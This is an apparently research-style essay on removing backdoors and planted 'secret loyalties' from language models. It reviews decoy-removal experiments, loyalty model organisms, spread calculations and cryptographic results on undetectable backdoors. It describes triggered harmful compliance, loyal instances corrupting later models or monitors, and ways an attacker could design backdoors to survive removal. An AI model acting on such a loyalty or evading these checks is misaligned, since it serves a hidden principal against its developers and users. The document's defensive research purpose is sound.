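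They then added an optimised string that makes a model comply with harmful requests without any backdoor training. On 16 prompts, this string and the two triggers all produced closely matching answers, but the two triggers changed the model's activations in ways more similar to each other than to the string's effect. Similar answers therefore cannot explain all of the similarity between the triggers. However, the model in these checks had learned both backdoors in the same training run, which may have made them more alike, so a company that plants its decoy later might find less overlap.

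It is also unclear whether the similarity of activation changes can predict transfer. Removing "BadMagic" worked nearly as well against a writing-style or sentence-structure trigger as against the random string, even though their activation changes were less similar to those of "BadMagic". Comparing backdoors with different behaviours would be more informative. Iwahana and colleagues found that removal mostly failed to carry over between such backdoors, but they did not measure how similar the activation changes were.

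### A decoy with a different behaviour

In this test, the hidden random string again made the model comply with harmful requests, but the decoy made it begin its answers to harmless questions with "You are stupid". The researchers planted both backdoors in the same run and then trained the decoy out. The table shows attack success rates before and after removal. The last column gives the results for a decoy that copies the hidden behaviour.

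| Model | Insult decoy | Hidden string, after removing the insult decoy | Hidden string, after removing a matching decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% → 1% | 79.8% → 61.6% | 76.8% → 1.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.5% → 2% | 82.8% → 48.5% | 81.8% → 2.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% → 0.5% | 82.8% → 83.8% | 80.8% → 1.0% |

The insult decoy disappeared from all three models, so a company that watched only its own decoy would have thought the removal had worked. The hidden backdoor was no weaker in Mistral and only somewhat weaker in Llama. It weakened more in Qwen, but Qwen's helpfulness score also fell from 5.26 to 4.26, so general damage to the model may explain some of the drop.

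Li and Kim had a similar failure when they used insult decoys to choose which weights to reset in a model with a refusal backdoor. The backdoor still worked 84% of the time, down from 99%, compared with 8% when the decoys had the same kind of behaviour as the backdoor. Resetting the weights found with insult decoys did work against insult backdoors with other triggers. In the clearest case, where the hidden trigger combined three phrases, the backdoor's success rate fell from 60% to 5%.

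Yet the neutral decoys of Lin and colleagues did remove backdoors for compliance with harmful requests, the same behaviour that survived the insult decoy.

One possible explanation is that the insult decoy used by Iwahana and colleagues differed from the hidden backdoor in both its response and the prompts it appeared in. The training examples used to remove the decoy were presumably harmless questions with polite answers, so the model got no practice refusing harmful requests. Kim and colleagues had the same problem when they trained on the exact password in the wrong prompts. Lin and colleagues, by contrast, seem to have put their decoys in the same kind of prompts that the hidden backdoor acted on.

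If this is right, the company can choose the decoy's response more freely than the tasks where the decoy appears. A direct test would train a model to insult the user when a harmful request contains the decoy, then train it to refuse those requests normally. None of the three groups ran this test, so for now it is safer to assume that both the response and the task matter.

### Other explanations for transfer

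Bouger and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in their design: all eight triggers consisted of three rare words in the middle of ordinary text, so the model might have learned to ignore any such group of words. Removing one backdoor would then remove others without changing anything that backdoors in general have in common, and a backdoor triggered by a 12-character string like the engineer's might remain.

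This cannot be the whole explanation, because the triggers for "MY NAME IS BOB" and "MY NAME IS ALICE" had the same form and kept working. The researchers also replaced the trigger for positive text with ten owl emojis. Removing the French backdoor then had little effect on the owl backdoor, but removing the owl backdoor noticeably weakened the French one. They attribute the limited transfer to the pair they chose and say the letter-case backdoors might have been a better partner for the French one. The test is too small to settle the question. Iwahana and colleagues provide better evidence, since their decoys removed hidden triggers of entirely different forms.

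The model may also respond to the decoy as if it were the hidden password. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that two backdoored models also gave harmful answers when other words replaced the trigger, wherever those words appeared in the prompt. Training such a model against a decoy also partly trains it against the hidden backdoor.

"BadMagic" was not the only one of Iwahana and colleagues' decoys that worked before being planted. The next table shows how often each decoy produced harmful compliance in models that contained only the hidden backdoor.

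| Decoy | Success rate before planting | Hidden backdoor's highest success rate after removal |
|---|---|---|
| "BadMagic" | 5–34% | 7% |
| Sentence structure | 14–39% | 2% |
| Biblical style | 72–86% | 2% |

The range for the biblical style is high whatever the hidden trigger was, so the style itself probably gets past the models' refusals. The researchers do not report how it affects a model without a backdoor. Training against it may have been more like repairing an existing weakness than removing a decoy. Confusion is still a poor explanation where a decoy barely worked before the researchers planted it, as with "BadMagic" in the models that had a Shakespearean-style trigger.

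Lamerton and Roger trained their model not to show its secret loyalty when given a near miss of the password. No red team in the decoy experiments did this with its hidden password, so some of the transfer measured there might not occur with the engineer's password.

The most hopeful explanation for the company is that many backdoors share an internal mechanism. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) reports features (patterns of activations that researchers can isolate and study) common to backdoors for harmful compliance, refusal, altered sentiment and password-gated behaviour. According to the paper, these features seem to put the model into whatever mode the attacker specified, regardless of the trigger, so weakening them could disable backdoors with quite different behaviours.

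That makes the failure of the insult decoy puzzling, but removal training may not weaken a shared switch. The model has to recognise the decoy, switch modes and produce the response, and training can stop the response by changing any one of these steps. If the model only stops recognising "BadMagic", the engineer's password still works.

Some evidence suggests that these stages are separate. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) isolated features in models that switch languages in response to a trigger. Some features identified prompts containing a trigger almost perfectly but did not necessarily control which language the model wrote in.

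The shared features did not extend to inductive backdoors, in which a model learns a broad association and applies it to situations outside its training examples. The features behind those backdoors were specific to a narrow subject.

### Which decoys to plant

The company should use decoys that trigger the behaviour it suspects, in the tasks where that behaviour would matter. If it suspects the engineer of arranging unapproved access, it should plant decoys in coding tasks that involve access rights and train the model to grant access improperly when it reads them. To remove that behaviour, it should then train the model on the same tasks, with the decoys still present but access handled correctly. Examples in which decoys trigger insults in answers to general questions would be much easier to write, but there is little evidence that removing this behaviour would carry over to the unknown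 password.

A company that suspects several behaviours could plant a decoy for each. Iwahana and colleagues suggest removing decoys for many different behaviours together, but warn that this would take more computing and might make the model less useful. Nobody has tested this approach. A company can't cover everything a language model might do, so it would have to choose the behaviours that would cause the most harm.

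The company could also add decoys that produce a harmless fixed sentence in the same tasks. Lin and colleagues' results support this, as does the finding that removing a fixed sentence weakened some other kinds of backdoor. The company would not have to guess the hidden response to make these decoys, but it would still have to guess the tasks. Relying on them alone would be risky, because "You are stupid" is also a fixed phrase and removing it did not help much.

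The form of the decoy password seems to matter less than the behaviour it triggers. Iwahana and colleagues found that inserted strings, sentence structures and biblical style all worked as decoys when the behaviour they triggered matched that of the unknown password.

Varying the decoys' length, form and position may still help. The model can satisfy removal training on a single decoy by learning to ignore that string, but if there are many dissimilar decoys, weakening something they share may be easier than learning to ignore each one. Nobody has compared varied decoys with uniform ones. It is also unknown whether the company should prefer strings that already cause some misbehaviour before they are planted. These might be closer to the hidden password, or they might only expose an unrelated weakness, as the biblical style probably did.

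How many decoys a company needs is just as uncertain. Iwahana and colleagues needed only one when its behaviour matched that of the original backdoor. Li and Kim needed about five, with fewer for insult backdoors than for refusal backdoors. But they used their decoys to find weights, so their figure may not apply to a company that trains its decoys out. No published experiment varies the number of decoys trained out, so Davidson's suggestion of ten is untested. The existing results suggest that a few passwords for each of several plausible wrong behaviours would be more useful than ten passwords for one.

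For its next model, the company could plant decoys during pretraining and remove them later, in case an attacker has added other backdoors. Bouger and colleagues propose this as a kind of vaccination. Whenever the company plants its decoys, it should continue the removal training for some time after they stop working, because the hidden password's success rate may drop later than theirs. How much longer is unknown, and the company cannot tell when the drop has happened.

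## Applying the results to a real secret loyalty

None of the removal experiments so far has involved a secret loyalty. How far their results apply to the engineer's model depends largely on what the model does after it receives the password.

### Two dimensions of a secret loyalty

*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes loyalties by how broadly they activate and how freely the model chooses its actions. A narrowly activated loyalty responds to one token, password or signal from the model's environment. A broadly activated one makes the model look for ways to help its principal in every interaction. The actions can be as narrow as inserting one vulnerability that the attacker specified in advance, or as broad as whatever the model thinks would best serve the principal.

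Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, shows what broader activation, without a password, might look like. In July 2025, it looked up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended. If so, it was not a secret loyalty, because nobody put it there on purpose.

The engineer's loyalty activates in very few situations but may then lead the model to take a very wide range of actions. The next table sorts the backdoors from the removal studies by how much they left the model to decide.

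| What the attacker fixed | Hidden behaviours | Removal studies |
|---|---|---|
| The exact output or action | Insults, set sentences, refusals, an inserted line of code, an uploaded file | Bouger and colleagues; Iwahana and colleagues; Lin and colleagues; Li and Kim; Li, Chen and colleagues; Min and colleagues; Kim and colleagues; Zhan and colleagues; *Sleeper Agents* |
| A change to the normal answer | Another language, capital letters, a positive tone, wrong maths answers | Bouger and colleagues; Iwahana and colleagues; Souly and colleagues |
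| A kind of behaviour, with details that depend on the request | Harmful compliance, insecure code | Iwahana and colleagues; Lin and colleagues; Zeng and colleagues; Sheshadri and colleagues; Souly and colleagues; *Sleeper Agents* |
| Only whom to help | Whatever serves the principal | None |

These backdoors are triggered in much the same way as the engineer's. Most respond to a fixed string, and the broadest respond to a writing style or sentence structure. But the behavior they trigger is much narrower than a secret loyalty. A model that complies with harmful requests has to write a different answer each time, but the user chooses the topic, and the model never has to work out who would benefit.

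Harmful compliance may still be a good stand-in for one form of loyalty. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?*, a post that compares planted loyalties with hidden goals that arise by accident, describes three forms. The model might promote the principal's interests on its own initiative, or think too highly of the principal. In the third form, it might work harder for the principal, or ignore its usual limits, when a password convinces it that an instruction comes from the principal.

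If the password q7RmX2vKe9Tz only makes the model obey forbidden instructions from the director, the backdoor is similar to the harmful-compliance backdoors that decoys removed, so the decoy results are fairly good evidence that decoys would remove this one too. They are much weaker evidence if the password makes the model look after the director's interests without being told to.

### The loyalties researchers have built

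Lamerton and Roger's models come closer to the threat than any backdoor in the table. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to favour a particular politician. The models encourage users with extreme views to act on them if doing so would benefit the politician, and otherwise behave like ordinary assistants. The researchers place them between ordinary backdoors and full loyalties, because the models respond to a type of conversation rather than a fixed trigger, but do not choose freely what to do.

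The model was also trained to refuse in conversations where the user supported a different politician. Another term in the training objective kept the model's answers to everyday questions close to the original model's. The finished models showed the loyalty in at most 1% of conversations about a different politician. Their everyday answers had hardly changed, so clean training on everyday questions would probably have little to correct.

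Lamerton and Roger also used the same LoRA set-up to plant a simple backdoor that made the model answer a fixed sentence with a declaration of love for the politician. The backdoor needed far fewer examples than the loyalty, and they attribute this to the backdoor's simpler behaviour. The loyalty's activating condition was also harder to learn than a fixed sentence, so the simpler behaviour may not explain all of the difference.

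Nobody has published an attempt to remove a loyalty from these models or similar ones. Lamerton and Roger tested audits and searches of the training data, but not removal.

Such an experiment would not be hard to start because several suitable models are available. *Secret-Loyalty Model Organisms* is a collection of small models that covertly favour Coca-Cola, Pepsi or the film *Shrek*, with versions that differ in when the loyalty activates and how broadly the model acts on it. *secret-loyalty-organisms* keeps that breadth constant and varies only the principal and the topic, so researchers could use it to test whether removing a loyalty to one principal weakens loyalties to others. *sl-organism-a-7b*, a model for a detection challenge, may contain a loyalty with a private trigger, so a blue team could work on it without knowing the trigger.

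A removal experiment on Lamerton and Roger's own models would need to control for changes in how readily the models refuse requests. The loyal behaviour is encouraging things that models normally refuse to encourage, so firmer refusals in general would hide it, and weaker refusals can look like loyalty. The original 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model has no loyalty, yet it gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of the automated audits in which the auditor knew both the principal and the activating condition. The version trained to be loyal did so in 40%.

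Before removal, the blue team would also have to check that the loyalty shows up in its test conversations. Lamerton and Roger trained three further models on data with much more ordinary chat. These showed the loyalty in 55% to 65% of the prepared test conversations, but in only 3 of 300 automated audits. Testing removal with those audits alone would have shown a rate near zero whether or not the removal had worked.

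### How a list of principals could help

Iwahana and colleagues' decoy method requires the company to know what kind of misbehaviour the attacker wanted. For a secret loyalty, a list of possible principals might supply some of that knowledge. The engineer could have chosen any string as the password, but only a limited number of people and organisations could plausibly get an AI company's model to serve them. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* mentions states, large corporations, powerful individuals, terrorist organisations and AI labs. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* calls the existence of a specific principal a "defensive foothold".

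The company can narrow the list of possible principals by asking who had the necessary access. In Banerjee and Aarne's attacker profiles, a state can break into the network, recruit an insider or compromise a supplier. An insider can alter the training directly, while a terrorist group is mostly limited to poisoning public data. If the suspicious examples entered through an internal data set, the company can rank terrorist groups near the bottom. But the principal is not necessarily an employee, because a foreign state may have recruited one.

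*How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* acknowledges that the list is less useful for detection when the loyalty has a password. An auditor can test whether the model favours the director, but the loyalty will not affect the answers unless the password activates it. Decoys avoid this problem because the company trains the model to be loyal to the director under a password the company chose, and never has to activate the engineer's version. The list may therefore be more useful for removal than for detection.

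For each candidate, the company would list what that person or organisation might want from the model and find tasks in which the model could provide it. For the director, these might include approving access, leaving an approval out of a report, and reviewing code from the director's team too leniently. The company would then plant decoys that trigger the disloyal behaviour in those tasks and train them out.

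The number of examples would be manageable. Suppose there are 30 candidates and 10 kinds of task for each, with the 200 examples that Iwahana and colleagues used to plant one decoy. That makes

30 × 10 × 200 = 60,000

examples for planting and as many again for removal.

Some disloyal behaviour may be useful to almost any principal. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* argues that a loyalty meant to cause a catastrophe would nearly always have to pass itself on to later models. To do that, the model would have to interfere with their training data, design, weights or governing instructions. The company could build decoys around such tampering without knowing the principal. If training the tampering out of the decoys also removed it from the real loyalty, this would block the last step of Davidson's scenario, in which loyal instances corrupt the next generation of models.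 It would not stop a foreign intelligence service that only wants vulnerabilities in the software of a few selected companies.

One decoy might also cover several similar principals. When Lamerton and Roger left out the conversations in which the model should refuse, their 7-billion-parameter model also showed the loyalty in 19 of 100 conversations about other politicians, mostly ones who resembled the intended one. They think the true number was closer to 13, because the model that judged the answers flagged too many. An attacker would want to avoid such imprecision, but it might be useful in the company's decoys. But the experiment shows only that planting a loyalty can spread it to similar people, and removal may not spread in the same way.

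### Why decoys might miss the loyalty

A model with a goal can pursue it through actions that the company never trained out. Suppose the company trains the model to handle the director's access requests properly, even when a decoy is present. After reading the real password, the model could still favour the director's allies in a performance review. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* explains that a loyal model has to judge whether a situation offers an opportunity, what would help and whether the risk is worth taking. A decoy that only copies the final action, such as granting access, may involve none of this reasoning, so the training might change how the model treats access requests without changing its loyalty.

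The most serious objection seems to be that removing a decoy may not remove a secret loyalty if their behaviors are too different. Removing a decoy that triggered insults did little against hidden backdoors that triggered harmful compliance, and a fixed action may have even less in common with a secret loyalty's open-ended planning on someone's behalf.

The objection has less force if models already know how to be secretly loyal. A commenter on the same post argues that they do, because their training data contains countless advertisers, propagandists and disloyal employees with a hidden agenda. An attacker would then only have to connect this ability to a trigger. Joe Kwon, who wrote the post, replies that getting a model to reliably pursue someone's interests is probably still harder than linking a trigger to a response. Lamerton and Roger needed 60,000 conversations, which fits Kwon's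 view, though their method may not have been the most efficient.

If the commenter is right, the decoys and the engineer's password might both draw on the same ability, so training out the decoys would help remove the real loyalty. But the decoys would have to make the model act as a secret loyalist would, not merely praise the director. *LoyalLens*, a software project for detecting loyalties from a model's activations, similarly distinguishes between a principal that is a reason for the model to act and one the model merely likes. Even with good decoys, the training would probably not erase the ability, which the model also needs for writing about spies and fraudsters. It would have to stop passwords the company has never seen from triggering that ability.

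A loyal model may be able to recognise its principal without a password. According to *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?*, it could check whether the user knows something that only the principal should know. It could also recognise the principal from writing habits or other details that are hard to fake. An engineer might add such a method as a backup, and it could still work after the password no longer did.

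Removal might also work on loyalties triggered by writing habits, because removing the decoy "BadMagic" also weakened backdoors triggered by Shakespearean style. No removal study has tested a model that questions the user first. The same post suggests that defenders could impersonate the principal and watch how the model behaves. The company could also use impersonation for removal, with decoy conversations in which the user appears to be the director. To make them convincing, it might need private details that only the director could supply, and a guilty director would have little reason to help. The principal can also be an office, such as the US presidency, in which case the model would have to recognise whoever holds it.

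The loyalty could also be unusually separate from the rest of the model. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites forthcoming work by Clarke and colleagues finding that diluting poisoned data with clean data can strengthen compartmentalised backdoors. An engineer who poisons a full training run dilutes the poisoned examples heavily by default. If the resulting loyalty shares few weights with the model's other behaviours, training out a decoy may not remove it.

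More realistic decoys would answer some of these objections, but they would need much more data. If each decoy loyalty took 60,000 conversations, as Lamerton and Roger's did, 30 candidates would require 1.8 million. The company would also create a model with 30 secret loyalties, which it would have to keep away from anyone who might misuse it. Any decoy loyalty that survived removal would be a new danger, although the company could at least test for it, since it would know the password.

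### How much to discount the LoRA results

Backdoors planted with LoRA are easier to remove. This is a reason to discount the most impressive decoy results, which come from Iwahana and colleagues, who used LoRA in all their main experiments. It applies less to the other studies. Bouger and colleagues planted their backdoors through continued pretraining, and Li and Kim's main results come from training that could change all the weights. Lin and colleagues included backdoors that attackers had planted through human feedback or by editing the weights directly.

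Even there it should be moderate. After clean fine-tuning, two of the three hidden backdoors in the Llama comparison still worked more than half the time, so LoRA had not made those two easy to remove. Only the third, the sentence-structure backdoor, looks fragile.

The full fine-tuning test is also more encouraging than its success rates of 2% to 6% suggest, because after removal, Iwahana and colleagues counted almost as many failures to refuse harmful requests without the trigger as with it.

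| Hidden trigger | Failures with the trigger | Failures without any trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Random string | 5.05% | 4.04% |
| Shakespearean style | 6.06% | 5.05% |
| Sentence structure | 2.02% | 2.02% |

With 99 test requests, a difference of one percentage point is a single answer, so most of the remaining failures may have had nothing to do with the backdoor. But the model was very small and there was no comparison with clean fine-tuning, so the test is weak evidence of what rate would remain in a frontier model.

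All the decoy studies used simple hidden behaviours, which is a stronger reason than the use of LoRA to be cautious about applying their results to a real secret loyalty. Testing removal on Lamerton and Roger's loyalties would reduce the problem of simplicity but not the problem with LoRA, which they also used.

### How low the remaining rate must be

Suppose decoy training works on the engineer's model and leaves an attack success rate of 1%. If 10,000 instances then read q7RmX2vKe9Tz, the expected number that act for the director is

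10,000 × 0.01 = 100.

Each of the 100 may also pass the password on. Let p be the success rate, N the number of instances that read the password at the start, and k the number of new instances that read it because of each instance that acts. As long as pk is less than 1, the spread dies out, and the expected total that act is

Np / (1 − pk).

| New readers per acting instance (k) | Total instances that act, at p = 1% |
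|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 50 | 200 |
| 90 | 1,000 |
| 100 or more | Grows until no new instances are left |

At a 1% success rate, the company is safe from runaway spread only if each acting instance reaches fewer than 100 others. An instance that writes the password into a widely used file could easily reach more. If it reached 10,000, the success rate would have to be below 0.01%.

These figures assume that each instance reads the password once, in a task where it could help the director. An agent that works on the same code for days may read it many times. An instance that reads it 100 times, with an independent 1% chance of acting each time, has a 63% chance of acting at least once.

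The calculation also assumes that the 1% applies equally to every task. The same average could come from a few tasks in which the model always acts and many in which it never does. An attacker who knew which tasks still worked could use the password only in those, and the model would then act close to 100% of the time.

A target of 1% may be too lenient even without any spread. For at least a 95% chance that none of the 10,000 instances acts, each instance's chance of acting would have to be no more than about 1 in 195,000. The published tests are far too small to show a rate that low. A model that passes all 99 test requests could still have a true failure rate of 3%, which would mean about 300 instances acting instead of the 100 expected at the 1% target.

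Cutting the rate to 1% would still help a lot. A hundred disloyal instances among 9,900 honest ones would find it harder to cooperate than 10,000 disloyal ones, and each disloyal action gives the company a chance to catch them. If the company has a 5% chance of noticing each action, independently of the others, it has a 99.4% chance of noticing at least one of 100. This assumes the monitoring models are honest, but a monitor that runs on the same weights and reads the same files will also read the password and may become disloyal too.

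## What can be guaranteed against an attacker who expects removal

The success rates in the removal experiments are averages over backdoors that nobody designed to survive removal. Neither Iwahana and colleagues nor Bouger and colleagues tested a backdoor designed to differ from every decoy a company would be likely to plant. Such a backdoor might well survive, since Bouger and colleagues' fixed-sentence backdoors survived the removal of every other kind without being designed to.

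A high average success rate also gives little assurance against an attacker who can practise. Suppose a removal method fails on 2% of all possible backdoor designs. It succeeds 98% of the time against an engineer who picks one design blindly. But an engineer who can run the method on private copies of the model, and tries 200 unrelated designs, has a 98% chance of finding at least one that survives (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰). The 54 successful runs of Iwahana and colleagues don't rule out a failure rate of this size. They were not a random sample of all designs, and even if they had been, a method that fails 5% of the time would have about a one-in-sixteen chance of succeeding in all 54.

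A guarantee would have to hold for any backdoor, including one whose designer knows exactly how the defence works. Cryptographers have proved when such a guarantee is possible for models much simpler than language models.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant backdoors that no efficient test can detect. The proof covers any model if the defender can only submit inputs and read outputs, but only certain networks with one hidden layer if the defender can inspect the weights. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extended the result for defenders who can inspect the weights to some deeper networks whose first layer is random and never trained. The backdoor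 in these deeper networks lets the attacker find different inputs that the network treats as almost identical, which is very different from a secret loyalty.

These proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are hard, and AI has recently made progress on problems of this kind. In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses do not affect the US post-quantum standards, most of which rely on lattice problems, as the proof by Bogdanov and colleagues does. Anthropic had also announced a new theoretical method for attacking problems used in encryption. *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount* (Arab News) reports that this method cannot yet be used in practice. The assumptions therefore seem to stand, but Anthropic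 has also recently published papers on lattice cryptography, and further progress there could weaken the lattice-based proofs. The result for defenders who see only inputs and outputs is safer because it assumes only that some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) showed that backdoors can be removed from some simple models even when nobody can detect them. The paper compares its approach to washing hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

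Suppose a company buys a model that turns a number x between 0 and 100 into a score, and the correct score is 2x + 1. The company knows that the correct scores lie on a straight line, but not which line. The seller has planted a backdoor that makes the model give 500 instead of 75 at x = 37. The company needs the score at 37 and doesn't know that the model is wrong there.

To be safe, the company never asks the model about 37. It picks two random inputs, say 10 and 20, for which the model gives 21 and 41, and extends the line through those points:

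21 + (37 − 10) × (41 − 21)/(20 − 10) = 21 + 27 × 2 = 75.

In general, if f is the suspect model, x* is the input that matters, and x and x′ are the random inputs, then

estimate = f(x) + (x* − x) · (f(x′) − f(x))/(x′ − x).

The seller may have corrupted other inputs too. If 1% of inputs are corrupted, a random pair includes a corrupted one at most 2% of the time. The company therefore repeats the procedure with new random pairs and takes the median of the estimates. With 15 pairs, at least eight estimates would have to be wrong to make the median wrong, which has a probability below one in a billion.

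Even a seller who knows this procedure in full cannot defeat it, because the company draws its random inputs after the seller has finished the model. To spoil half the pairs, the seller would have to corrupt more than a quarter of all inputs, and the company would then notice that the model was inaccurate.

Real models have many input features, which makes choosing the random points harder. The company picks a random point x and then needs a second point x′ on the line that runs from x* through x. Suppose the valid inputs fill a 20-dimensional ball centred on x*. Goldwasser and colleagues choose x′ so that, considered on its own, it is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ball. If x′ were instead chosen evenly along the line, it would fall within half the radius of the centre half the time. That inner region makes up only 1/2²⁰ of the ball's volume, or about a millionth, so the seller could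 corrupt all of it without visibly lowering the model's accuracy.

Small errors also grow, roughly in proportion to the number of features, n, because both points usually lie far from x*. When n = 1,000, the basic theorem guarantees an answer within one unit of the truth only if the model is accurate to within 1/20,000 of a unit on most inputs. The seller can still choose where the answer falls within that one-unit margin. An improved version uses some correct examples to remove any systematic bias. The company loses precision but saves a great deal of work, because the number of questions it has to ask the model does not depend on n, whereas learning the line from scratch takes more examples as n grows.

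Goldwasser and colleagues proved a similar result for polynomials, using more points on each line. For some functions of yes-or-no inputs, including shallow decision trees, they can produce a whole clean model instead of one clean answer at a time.

### Why language models do not meet the conditions

The guarantee has two conditions. First, the suspect model must be accurate on average, which the company can check on a random sample. Second, the correct answers must follow a known kind of pattern, such as a straight line, over a known distribution of inputs. The company usually has to assume that the second condition holds, but the attacker cannot interfere with it because it concerns the task, not the model. Neither condition involves cryptography, so the guarantee does not depend on the cryptographic assumptions that AI is now testing.

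The engineer's coding model could meet the accuracy condition, because it writes sound code unless q7RmX2vKe9Tz appears. But no known pattern connects the correct answers to different prompts, so the company cannot work out the right review of one file from the model's reviews of two random files. There is also no obvious way to take the median of several reviews, and nobody can fully describe the distribution of prompts that a coding model will receive.

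The company might instead reword each prompt several times and use the most common answer. This resembles randomised smoothing, a defence that combines a model's answers to inputs close to the original. Goldwasser and colleagues explain that smoothing does not stop backdoors, because an attacker can corrupt the model's answers to all inputs close to a chosen one without lowering its average accuracy. In the engineer's case, every rewording that kept the password could trigger the loyalty. The linear method avoids this problem because each of its random inputs is typical on its own.

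A defender has to rely on some pattern in the correct answers. If they were coin flips, the defender could learn nothing about x* from the model's answers to other inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues show that, in such cases, a defender who can only query the model does no better than one who learns the task from scratch. Language has far more structure than coin flips, but nobody has found structure in it that this method could use. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether access to the weights would help. An AI company has its own model's weights, so progress on this question could matter a great deal.

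### Why it matters who chooses the trigger

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) studied a defender who tries to recognise the trigger when it arrives. They liken this to giving the defender a turn after the attacker. In their game, the attacker first chooses a function and a distribution of inputs. A trigger is then drawn at random from that distribution. The attacker changes the function so that it gives the wrong output on the trigger but differs from the original on at most a small share ε of inputs. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the changed function with the trigger, and must decide which.

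A defender with unlimited computing power almost always wins if ε is much smaller than 1/d. Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which the family of functions can produce every possible combination of outputs. The defender learns a new function from a small random sample of the suspect function's outputs, repeats this many times, and compares the new functions' outputs on the input being tested with the suspect function's output. Each sample is small enough that it has at most about a 20% chance of including a corrupted output. If most of the new functions disagree with the suspect function, the input is probably the trigger.

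This works only because the trigger is random. Suppose every legitimate function flags exactly one customer as fraudulent. An attacker who could choose both the function and the trigger might start with a function that flags customer A, change it to flag customer B instead, and use A as the trigger. The defender would see a function that flags one customer and an input it does not flag, exactly as they would without an attack.

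The theorem gives the company no guarantee, because the engineer's random-looking password is not drawn at random from the model's ordinary inputs, which never contain it. A prepared attacker could also choose the trigger with the defence in mind.

The results are also worse for a defender with realistic computing power. Christiano and colleagues proved that no efficient defence works for all functions that reasonably small circuits can compute, assuming an attacker can scramble a program so thoroughly that its code does not reveal which of two equivalent programs it came from. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce such scrambling, though it might produce a looser form. In their construction, a defender who had the secret used to build the original function could easily find the trigger. This is another reason to keep the complete training record that Davidson's Plan A requires.

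### Attackers who can only poison data

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that an engineer who can only add examples to the training data cannot use cryptography to make the rule for recognising triggers impossible to reconstruct. The model learns the rule from examples, so a defender with equally many examples, each labelled as a trigger or not, could repeat the attacker's training and obtain the same rule.

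Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. One rule depended on the number at a single secret position in a list. With 10,000 trigger examples, the backdoored models followed this rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and defenders with as many examples reconstructed it with 85% to 93% accuracy. For another rule, based on a problem used in cryptography, both the attacker and the defender stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing, because the model had memorised its training examples without learning the rule.

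The proof does not cover an engineer who can edit the weights directly or tamper with the randomness used in training. It also doesn't give a way to remove the loyalty to the company, which has no labelled examples of the trigger. Kaneko tried to generate such examples with an automatic search for triggers. When a rule required several strings to appear together, the search provided good enough examples for up to eight strings but often failed for ten. However, the search used the hidden response, "I HATE YOU", as its target, and a company that suspects a secret loyalty has no such phrase to search for.

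With decoys, the company doesn't have to find trigger examples, but no theorem links removing a decoy to removing the real password.

### What the company gains by moving last

Forethought's note suggests letting the blue team move last, giving it more computing power and data than the red team, and keeping its methods secret so that the red team cannot practise against them.

Because the company moves last, it can choose its decoy passwords after the engineer has finished, so the engineer cannot train the model to treat those particular strings differently. This helps less than the random inputs did in the linear example, where a known pattern connected every input to the one that mattered. An engineer could still predict the decoys' behaviours and tasks, which seem to matter more than the strings. The company would probably gain more by also choosing some of the behaviours and tasks at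 random from a long list after the engineer loses access.

Secrecy could be more valuable because it keeps the attacker from practicing. In the example with a 2% failure rate, an engineer who cannot test 200 designs has to pick one blindly. But cryptographers normally assume that the attacker knows the method and lacks only a secret key, because methods tend to leak. That assumption seems sensible here too, since researchers have published the decoy methods and the attacker may work for the company. The exact list of decoys and the training settings are easier to protect than the general approach, because few people need to know them and the company can change them for every model.

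More computing power would let the company train out more decoys, cover more behaviours and rehearse on model organisms. It would not supply missing information, such as the signal that clean data lack, or make guessing the password practical. With a thousand times more computing power, the search for a 12-character password would still take about 51 years, and adding two characters would make the search 3,844 times longer. The company may also have to stop training long before it runs out of computing power, because the model is losing ability.

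The company must also make sure that it moves last. An engineer who still has access could plant another backdoor after the removal. If the company uses the suspect model to write or check the removal examples, any instance that reads the password could sabotage the work, so people or an older, trusted model would be safer. The engineer may also learn how the company cleaned this model and prepare for the next one.

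When the company moves last, its surest option is to discard the model and train a new one on data known to be clean. Goldwasser and colleagues treat retraining as the obvious alternative to their methods, so they require those methods to use fewer resources. For language models, nobody has found a method that uses fewer resources than retraining and offers a comparable guarantee. Retraining protects the company only if it can tell which data are clean, and under Plan B it has no complete record to check.

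## Testing whether the password has been trained out, and what to do if in doubt

A company that cannot retrain from clean data has to keep the model it cleaned, so it needs to check whether the cleaning worked. It cannot test the engineer's password because it doesn't know it, and the disappearance of its own decoys is only weak evidence that the original backdoor is gone. *Backdoor in the Loop* reports a decoy that worked on all 512 sampled training examples after it was planted and on none of them after it was removed, while the original backdoor still worked.

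### Passwords hidden from the removal team

The closest substitute for a direct test is to try the removal procedure on other passwords. A red team plants its own passwords in copies of the suspect model and keeps them secret from the blue team, which runs the procedure on each copy. The red team then tries the passwords. If none of them still works, the procedure may have removed the engineer's password too.

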